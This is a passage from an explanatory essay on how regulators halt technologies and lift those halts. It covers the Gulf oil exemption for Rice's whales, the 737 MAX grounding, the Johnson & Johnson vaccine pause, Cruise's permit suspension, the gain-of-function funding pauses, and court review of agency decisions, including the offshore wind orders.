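Scientists estimate that about 51 Rice's whales remain, all in the Gulf. Their number fell by as much as 22 per cent after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, cites a federal estimate of about 17 per cent. Scientists have warned that one more death could endanger future reproduction.

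Drilling had not stopped when Hegseth asked for the exemption. He was concerned that environmental groups might persuade a court to set aside the biological opinions, which would halt oil and gas activity. His argument was precautionary, since he wanted to remove that threat before knowing whether it would materialise. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* reports that he cited one trade-press article and one company's statement to show that legal uncertainty was already disrupting investment. The D.C. Circuit had not let NMFS act on a worst case for whales, but the national-security clause sets no standard of evidence for the secretary.

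The order requires the existing protective measures to continue, such as steps to avoid hitting Rice's whales, and defines the exempt activities as including them. This is contrary to a KIOS report that companies would no longer need to follow the protections for whales. But the Harvard programme considers it unclear how anyone could enforce the measures under the Act now that section 7 no longer applies.

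No court has yet ruled on whether Hegseth's finding was justified. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a challenge to the 2025 NMFS opinion because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November a district court in Washington dismissed three suits against the exemption itself, holding that only appeals courts could hear them. The groups that sued had 60 days to appeal. They had already filed and withdrawn petitions in the appeals courts (Nossaman, 2026, *God Squad Litigation Update*), and the Act's 90-day limit for new petitions has passed. The remaining petitioners are oil and gas interests. The Fifth Circuit is due to hear argument on 6 January 2027 about whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption, so the case could leave the whales with less protection than the order gives them.

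### Changing the rules without changing the Act

The government can also weaken section 7 by redefining its terms. In November 2025 FWS and NMFS proposed to restore much of their 2019 consultation rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) keeps the existing test, under which biologists count a consequence only if it would not occur without the action and is "reasonably certain to occur", but would bring back guidance on what counts as reasonably certain. The 2019 guidance required "clear and substantial information", the standard that the D.C. Circuit relied on in the lobster case. In May 2026 NMFS still listed the consultation rule as proposed on its page *2025 Proposed Rules to Revise Endangered Species Act Regulations*. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions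 to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026) describes final rules, but they concern other parts of the Act.

The "harm" rule, by contrast, is final. Harm is one form of take, and for decades its definition included significant damage to habitat that actually killed or injured wildlife. The services repealed that definition, effective 14 September 2026. The same day, they told their staff that take covers only acts aimed at particular animals. On that reading, accidentally hitting a whale with a ship is not take.

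Section 7 is unchanged, and biologists must still consider accidental deaths and lost habitat when they judge jeopardy. But if such deaths no longer count as take, the services may not need to issue incidental take statements for them, and could lose the limits and protective conditions those statements contain. National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* calls the availability of these statements the critical question for agencies and developers. Opponents have filed seven lawsuits, including one by 21 state attorneys general, according to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*.

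### A fixed limit or case-by-case balancing

Weighing benefits against harms one project at a time can destroy a species even if every decision looks sensible. Suppose a fish species lives in only ten rivers, and companies propose a dam on each. Each dam would bring $50 million in benefits but wipe out the fish in its river, a loss the agency values at $30 million. The agency would approve all ten dams, and the species would go extinct. It could avoid this by valuing the last populations more highly than the first, but nobody has a reliable figure for their value, and each developer would argue for a low one.

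Under a fixed limit, biologists might accept the first five dams and find that a sixth would jeopardise the species. The agency doesn't need to put a monetary value on the fish, and the sixth developer has a strong reason to find another design. The limit is less fair to that developer, who is restricted because the first five dams used up the room under it, even if the sixth dam would be the most valuable. The limit also doesn't protect the fish until the threshold is reached, so the fish may lose half its rivers without anyone having to show that the dams were worth it.

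Political pressure affects the two designs differently. An agency that weighs growers' losses against harm to wildlife can change its conclusion by choosing a different estimate of the losses or a lower value for wildlife, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether politics or new evidence caused the change. Under a fixed limit, anyone who wants a forbidden project has to redefine the limit or get an exception. The Tellico override was at least public and confined to one dam. Congress did something similar for lobster fishers in December 2022, with a clause in a spending law that treats their fishery as complying with the Act until the end of 2028.

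An exception can also protect the limit, since a law that allows no exceptions is more likely to be repealed. The ordinary exemption process does this fairly well, because officials must explain why a project is worth the risk to a species. The national-security clause requires much less. Under it, one official's finding was enough to exempt an entire regional industry for as long as the activities continue, without anyone weighing the benefits of the oil against the risk to the whales.

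## Emergency suspensions and how they are lifted

When a product already in use may be about to kill someone, an agency can issue an emergency suspension without waiting for a full hearing. It has less time than biologists judging whether a proposed dam would harm a fish, who can take months because the dam hasn't been built. After the suspension, the agency has to find out whether it was right and decide when people may use the product again.

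### The parts of an emergency order

On 13 March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX passenger jet after two crashes that killed everyone on board. The text of the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), takes up less than two pages and shows how little an agency needs to ground a whole fleet.

Under the aviation statute, the FAA's administrator can issue an immediately effective order after determining that a safety emergency exists and requires immediate action.

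The standard of proof is low. The acting administrator found "some similarities" between the crashes that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". OSHA could not have limited benzene on a mere possibility. The lower standard is justified mainly because the agency expects to learn more soon. It can lift the order if its suspicion proves wrong, but it cannot undo a crash. The order's short duration is a weaker justification, since a short halt also prevents harm only for a short time.

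The order took effect at once. Aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing but not take off again. The ban covered American airlines everywhere and all airlines in United States territory. The FAA made exceptions for flights without passengers to storage or repair bases, and for test flights of design changes, which were part of the work needed to lift the order. Pilots who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight, and airlines could lose their operating certificates.

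Any hearing comes after the suspension takes effect. Anyone with a substantial interest in the grounding order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The FAA acknowledged in the order that lifted the ban, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), that it also had to begin its own proceeding immediately and give it priority where practicable. It did not publish a proposed repair rule for public comment until August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding.

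The order had no end date, whereas an emergency pesticide suspension can lapse after 90 days. An expiry date protects the owner from agency delays, but those delays can then put a dangerous product back on the market. Under an open-ended order, any delay hurts the owner, even when the agency is at fault.

The FAA said little about the conditions for lifting the order. The administrator would rescind it once the ban was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". The agency did not yet know what had gone wrong in the second crash, so it could hardly list the repairs needed and had to set the specific conditions during the halt.

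### The 737 MAX between the two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

Suspicion soon fell on software called MCAS. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had, and mounted them higher and further forward. In some extreme manoeuvres this made the pilots' control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS corrected the feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on the Lion Air aircraft that sensor was wrong. The pilots kept correcting the stabiliser, but MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

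On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots which procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved on its own, but it did not ground the aircraft. Officials had deleted the draft's only reference to MCAS, which the pilots' manuals did not mention. The FAA's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive left pilots without enough understanding of MCAS and required no training on it.

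On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, without a repair, there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. They assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS malfunctioned. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) confirms these figures from FAA documents and gives the fleet's life as 30 years and its expected size as 4,800 aircraft. Good Morning America reported the same number of crashes but a fleet life of about 45 years.

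The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. A rough calculation shows why that might have seemed acceptable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years:

4,800 × 30 / 15 = 9,600

About 390 aircraft flying for seven months add up to roughly 230 aircraft-years. On these figures, the chance of another crash before the repair was between 2 and 3 per cent, which gives an expected loss of four or five lives.

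That result assumes that only 1 in 100 crews would fail to handle the fault, and there was already some evidence against this. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and survived with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had therefore crashed. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but if half of all crews failed, the calculation would predict more than one crash before July.

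Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS command and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in four seconds. Boeing could not find any record of having told the FAA about the test.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish which senior officials had seen the crash estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and judged the agency harshly, but their main criticism is hard to dispute. The FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous and was relying on pilots to control it until Boeing finished a repair. Boeing told one pilots' union in November 2018 that the repair might take "six weeks-ish".

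### How the 737 MAX came to be grounded

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crash killed 157 people and brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

China and Indonesia grounded their 737 MAX aircraft the next day, 11 March. Chinese airlines had 97 of them, about a quarter of the world's fleet, though FlightGlobal notes that people could still attribute the decision to politics. Singapore followed on 12 March with a wider ban that covered both versions of the aircraft and foreign airlines as well as its own, according to Fortune (2019). By the end of that day, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had stopped flights, and the European Union's aviation agency had grounded the aircraft across its region. New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam followed on 13 March, as did Canada later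 that day, a few hours before the United States.

Other countries had usually followed the FAA's judgement on American aircraft. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* treated China's early grounding of the plane as a challenge to the FAA's authority. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify doing so.

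The FAA changed its mind because of satellite data and a part from the wing flaps. Satellites had tracked the Ethiopian aircraft, and analysts worked on the data through 12 March and into the early hours of 13 March. That morning Boeing also called Bahrami and showed him that the paths of the two flights were similar when one was laid over the other. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had found the flap part in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami walked to the acting administrator's office and told him that they had to ground the fleet. The FAA announced its decision at 3 p.m.

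Canada's transport minister gave much the same reason a few hours earlier, citing a "similar profile" in the two flights, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019). The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019) called the similarities "possible but unproven". Most of the countries that acted earlier did not have this evidence and relied on the coincidence of two crashes.

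An invented example shows how much that coincidence was worth. Suppose the fleet had made 500,000 flights and comparable jets have one fatal crash in every 5 million. The expected number of crashes is then 0.1. If crashes are independent, the chance of two or more is:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005

The chance of seeing such a pair of crashes in one aircraft type by luck is about 1 in 200. That isn't conclusive, because a regulator watching 20 types would have nearly a 1 in 10 chance of seeing such a pair in at least one of them. But the 737 MAX also had a known fault that Boeing had not yet repaired, which made a shared cause much more likely than for two crashes chosen at random. The FAA could reasonably have acted on 11 March. In 2025 it grounded the MD-11 after one crash.

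### What it took to lift the grounding

The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in American history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). By November 2020 the FAA had identified seven problems and required a change for each (FAA, 2020).

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
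| MCAS could push the nose down again and again | It can act only once each time the sensors show a high angle |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit on MCAS leaves pilots enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone |
| Crews could not manage the failure and the many warnings it set off | Boeing wrote or revised eight procedures, and pilots receive more training |
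| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every 737 MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Flight computers monitor each other and shut down false commands |
| Someone had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed | Repairers make an independent final check, and airlines test both sensors before an aircraft returns to service |

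Engineers could test most of these changes directly, for example by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator to see whether MCAS stayed off, then checking the result in flight. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review. They spent over 60,000 hours on it, including about 50 hours of their own flight or simulator tests, and analysed over 4,000 hours of tests by Boeing. The FAA made every decision on whether the new software complied with its rules, delegating none to Boeing. Airline crews from several countries tried out the new procedures. A board of experts who had played no part in the original approval checked Boeing's proposals.

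The review also found problems unrelated to the crashes. Some wires were too close together. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, although they had done so in simulators. The FAA also accused Boeing of fitting weakened wing parts to 178 of the 737 MAX aircraft and to 133 aircraft of an older 737 model. The older model was never grounded, and the agency dealt with the fault there through inspections. An agency can therefore keep a halt in place over faults that would not have led it to impose one. This is sensible when repairs are easy to make on parked aircraft, but it prolongs the halt by months for reasons unrelated to the original danger.

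The FAA approved the new design on 17 November 2020 and signed the order lifting the ban the next day. For aircraft already on the American register, the order took effect only when the agency published a directive. The directive replaced the ban on the whole model with a requirement that owners repair each aircraft before it flew again. Airlines also had to train their pilots. Ethiopian investigators had not finished their report, but the FAA judged that it understood the causes well enough to test a repair.

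The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, said he was "100 percent" confident in the aircraft. According to Flying, victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and what they saw as the agency's close ties with Boeing. Other regulators examined the same data from Boeing and made their own decisions. The European agency cleared the aircraft in January 2021. China approved the changes that December, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA lifted its order.

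### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the agencies knew of fewer than one case per million.

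They took such a small number of cases seriously because clots with low platelet counts are extremely rare. The pattern also resembled one that European regulators had linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used similar technology. Doctors also needed to be warned that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

The pause was a recommendation rather than an order, but vaccination sites across the country followed it almost at once. It disrupted vaccination less than it would have earlier in the year, because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were widely available and Johnson & Johnson's made up less than 5 per cent of the doses given in the United States.

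Over the next ten days, officials searched for more cases and asked doctors to report them. By 23 April they had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million recipients. All 15 were women, and three had died. The rate was about 7 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49, and about 1 per million for older women.

The CDC then compared those cases with the illness the vaccine would prevent. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, it expected about 7 clotting cases and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from Covid-19. For every million doses given to women aged 50 or over, it expected 1 clotting case and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 394 deaths. The benefits clearly outweighed the risk for older women, but the balance was closer for younger women, who could usually get a different vaccine.

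The CDC's outside advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine again for all adults. Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies lifted the pause the same day and added a warning to the vaccine's information sheets. Officials ended the pause because they could estimate the risk, tell patients about it and show doctors how to treat it, although the vaccine had not been changed and nobody had fully explained how it caused the clots.

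The effect on vaccination is harder to measure. In a survey that April by KFF, an American health-research organisation, 46 per cent of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, against 69 per cent for each of its two rivals. Such a survey cannot show whether people who distrusted the vaccine refused vaccination or chose another brand. The number of doses given each day in the United States peaked in mid-April and then fell. The pause may have contributed, but the number would probably have fallen soon anyway, because supply was catching up with demand in much of the country and many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose.

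The CDC and FDA became more cautious about the vaccine after lifting the pause. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose one of the other vaccines where possible. In May 2022, after confirming 60 clotting cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take an alternative. The April 2021 decision to lift the pause was not necessarily a mistake, since the risk was easier to justify when vaccines were new and scarce than when everyone could get a safer one.

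### Cruise's driverless cars

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers in driverless cars and to test cars without a driver. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation, that the way Cruise tested them posed an unreasonable risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.

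According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video of the accident that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them about the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video from the start. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had not described the dragging aloud.

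The department gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement but no date. It would not approve a new application until it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver in the car. Two days after the order, the company stopped driverless operations nationwide.

Cruise addressed the software fault fairly quickly. In November it recalled 950 cars and updated them to stay where they were after a similar collision. Engineers could test that change by simulating the accident again, but no software test could show whether Cruise would give officials a full account of the next accident. A regulator that depends on a company's own recordings needs to know that.

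Cruise's chief executive resigned that November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it began driving again in several cities with people behind the wheel. That year it also admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report about the accident. It never regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 and moved the technology into its driver-assistance work. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. Waymo, a rival that the order did not affect, kept running driverless taxis in San Francisco throughout.

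### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope it will show which natural mutations to watch for and help scientists develop vaccines in advance. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

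In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In the summer of 2014, several accidents at United States government laboratories became public. Workers at one CDC laboratory might have been exposed to live anthrax, another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes.

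On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the government later allowed roughly half of them to continue.

The government said the pause would last until it had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, but it did not say what finding would show the research to be safe enough. Scientists disagreed about the risk, and two of their estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and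 1 in 1,000 of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that his own laboratory would likely cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

Part of the gap came from differences between laboratories. Fouchier factored in his own laboratory's safeguards, including staff vaccination and equipment designed for the work, while Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records across many laboratories. More accident data could narrow this part of the gap. But even decades without an escape at one laboratory would be consistent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. By the three-over-n rule, ruling out that risk would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without an escape.

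The benefits were also hard to estimate, because the number of lives an experiment would save by identifying a mutation depended on whether the mutation appeared in nature and whether officials acted on the warning.

The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments one at a time. The government had agreed on who would decide, though it had not agreed on how dangerous the work was. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

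That agreement did not last. In May 2024 the White House issued a wider policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order directing officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The new pause covered work on any infectious agent or toxin, rather than only three viruses, if the work could have significant consequences for society and met one of several descriptions, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The order allowed 120 days to write the replacement policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. As in 2014, lifting the pause depended on a new policy rather than on a result that researchers could produce.

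### Why some halts end quickly

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and on 24 January it approved an inspection that would let each one return to service. The aircraft family, manufacturer and regulator were the same as in the 2019 grounding, but this one lasted less than three weeks.

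| Halt | Time until officials lifted it | What they could count or test |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | 10 days | Clotting cases per million doses |
| 737 MAX 9 door panels, 2024 | 18 days | The panel and its fastenings on each aircraft |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 20 months | How redesigned software behaved when parts failed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | 38 months | No measure that both sides accepted |
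| Cruise driverless cars, 2023 | Never lifted | How the cars behaved after a collision, but not whether the company would be candid |

A defined fault helps because it limits what anyone has to check. The door panel was one part in a known place, and mechanics could inspect it with ordinary tools. The fault in MCAS was also defined, but the system interacted with sensors, computers, warnings and pilots. Any repair could cause a new failure elsewhere, so the FAA had to examine the whole system.

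The vaccine could not be repaired, but officials could count the clotting cases quickly. The clots usually appeared within about two weeks of vaccination, millions of people had already had a dose, and the condition was distinctive enough for doctors to recognise. A ten-day review would have been useless if the clots had taken five years to appear. Laboratory escapes have none of these advantages, because they are rare and a single one could be catastrophic.

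The people who ask for a halt to end must also convince an authority that others trust. The FAA could not end the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX alone, partly because it had vouched for the aircraft until the last moment in March 2019. Other regulators wanted to see the evidence for themselves. It helped the CDC that its advisers published their figures and argued in public before they voted. In Cruise's case, the regulator could judge the evidence but no longer trusted the company that supplied it.

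A regulator with a poor procedure can still lift a halt in days, by counting only the harms it already knows about. If the FAA had accepted Boeing's first repair to the 737 MAX, it would have missed the faulty flight computers. When a halt drags on, it helps to ask what evidence would end it. The FAA could eventually answer with a list of seven problems and a test for most of them, but nobody could give a similar answer for gain-of-function research after 2014.

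## How courts review a halt

A company whose product an agency has halted can ask a court to set the halt aside. In the United States, most such cases come under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to act, whether it gave reasons that fit the evidence and whether it followed the required procedure. They don't ask whether they would have halted the product themselves. They normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so an agency can't justify a badly explained order with new reasons after someone sues.

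### Power, reasons and procedure

An agency's power to halt a technology depends on what its statute means. From 1984, under a Supreme Court decision known as *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion, and judges then enforce only the limits of that discretion. The 2024 decision therefore matters little to an agency with a clear emergency power, but it weakens one that relies on a doubtful reading of an old statute to halt a new technology.

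The leading case on the reasons an agency must give for its decisions concerned the withdrawal of a safety rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, and it expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded the rule. Carmakers were planning to use automatic belts that owners could easily detach, and the agency thought it could no longer predict much benefit.

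The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because an automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, protects a passenger who does nothing. Under *State Farm*, courts set aside an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise.

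The Court accepted that agencies must often decide before the evidence is conclusive. But an agency that cites "substantial uncertainty" must also explain why that uncertainty supports its choice over the others, whether it wants to halt something or leave it alone.

An agency must usually give notice and hear objections before acting, with exceptions for emergencies. A court that finds a fault in an agency's procedure or reasons normally leaves it free to try again, as OSHA did when it reissued its benzene limit. If the court finds that the agency lacks the legal power to act, the agency needs a new law, because better procedure or reasons can't supply that power.

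### Predictions at the edge of science

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let it control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Additive makers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, which was difficult because Americans also took in lead from food, water and old paint. The agency had no single study that proved its case and relied on several kinds of evidence, including studies of how the body absorbs lead from the air and of the dust that children swallow.

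The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger means a threat of harm, and that the more severe the harm, the less probable it needs to be. He wrote that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of knowledge. The EPA could draw a conclusion from many suggestive studies taken together. The judges still read the studies closely and would not have upheld a rule based on a hunch.

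OSHA lost the benzene case four years later partly because the plurality read a different statute as requiring proof of a significant risk. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "endanger" means, but they would still defer to the EPA's expert judgement about what the lead studies showed.

Courts give the same deference to agencies that allow a risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent repository existed. It acknowledged the uncertainty and said it had deliberately overestimated some other releases. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its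 expertise at the frontiers of science.

The Court decided *State Farm* 18 days later. The nuclear regulator won because it had disclosed what it did not know and explained why its assumption was acceptable for a limited purpose, whereas the highway agency lost because it had never examined the obvious alternative.

### Whales, sonar and the injunction test

Because a full case can take years, a party may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. The party must show that:

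- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court set out this version of the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California that would use powerful sonar to find quiet submarines. Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement.

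The justices drew different conclusions from the Navy's own estimates. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, cited 564 predicted physical injuries to marine mammals, including 436 to beaked whales, and about 170,000 disturbances of behaviour. Chief Justice Roberts emphasised a prediction of eight injuries a year to common dolphins, which lookouts can easily see. Part of the gap arose because nobody knew quite how sonar affected beaked whales, so the Navy had cautiously classed every predicted disturbance of one as a possible injury. The Navy also knew of no marine mammal injured by sonar in 40 years of training there, though an injured whale far out at sea could easily go unnoticed.

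The trial judge had let the exercises continue with six safeguards, and the Navy contested two of them. One required it to reduce sonar power by 75 per cent in sea conditions that carry sound unusually far. The other required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in its own procedure. This would have made the area of the shutdown zone 121 times as large. The lower courts expected few extra shutdowns because crews seldom saw marine mammals during exercises, but Navy officers said the interruptions would ruin training.

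The appeals court had held that a group with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient and required the harm to be likely. Almost any large activity could do lasting damage, so the lower standard would do little to limit injunctions. But the Court decided the case on a different ground, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the whales and to the plaintiffs' interest in observing them. It lifted both safeguards. The Court had refused to weigh such interests in *TVA v. Hill*, but it could do so in *Winter* because the law there required only an environmental study.

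Companies that want to suspend a halt must pass the same test.

### The offshore wind orders

The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leases the federal seabed to wind developers and approves their construction plans. On 22 August 2025 it ordered a halt to Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete. BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025) cites national security concerns without describing them and sets no end date. In court, the national security claim centred on electromagnetic emissions from the project's cable, according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected the claim in September, and the government did not appeal.

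On 22 December BOEM suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other projects. It cited new classified information about "the rapid evolution of relevant adversary technologies" in its letter to Empire Wind, another *Director's Order* (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2025). The suspension was for 90 days, but BOEM could extend it. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* gave the public explanation, which was that moving blades and reflective towers create radar "clutter" that can hide real targets and produce false ones. Radar clutter is a recognised problem, and the military had considered the projects' security effects before BOEM approved them.

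All five developers sued and won preliminary injunctions within six weeks. The dates below come from Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Offshore Wind* (2026), and the degrees of completion come from *Five for Five* (2026), a review by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

| Project | Share complete at the halt | Judge | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% | Lamberth | 12 January 2026 |
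| Empire Wind | 60% | Nichols | 15 January |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Almost 70% | Walker | 16 January |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | Murphy | 27 January |
| Sunrise Wind | About 45% | Lamberth | 2 February |

The government offered the judges a sealed military declaration that the developers could not read. In the Virginia case, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), even the developer's staff with security clearances had to wait for the military to decide whether they had a "need to know". This is a weakness in any review of secret evidence, because the people best able to find a technical mistake can't look for it. The government also argued, citing *Winter*, that courts should defer heavily to military judgement.

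Even so, the judges found faults in the government's case. The danger came from operating turbines, but BOEM had stopped construction at Vineyard Wind and let its 44 working turbines keep running. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational". Judge Jamar Walker noted inconsistencies between the sealed and public evidence. Roggenkamp's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) reports that Lamberth read the classified report and suggested that the concerns were less serious than the government had represented. BOEM had also waited about a month after receiving the information before acting. Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026) quotes Lamberth as saying he was "not persuaded that any such emergency exists".

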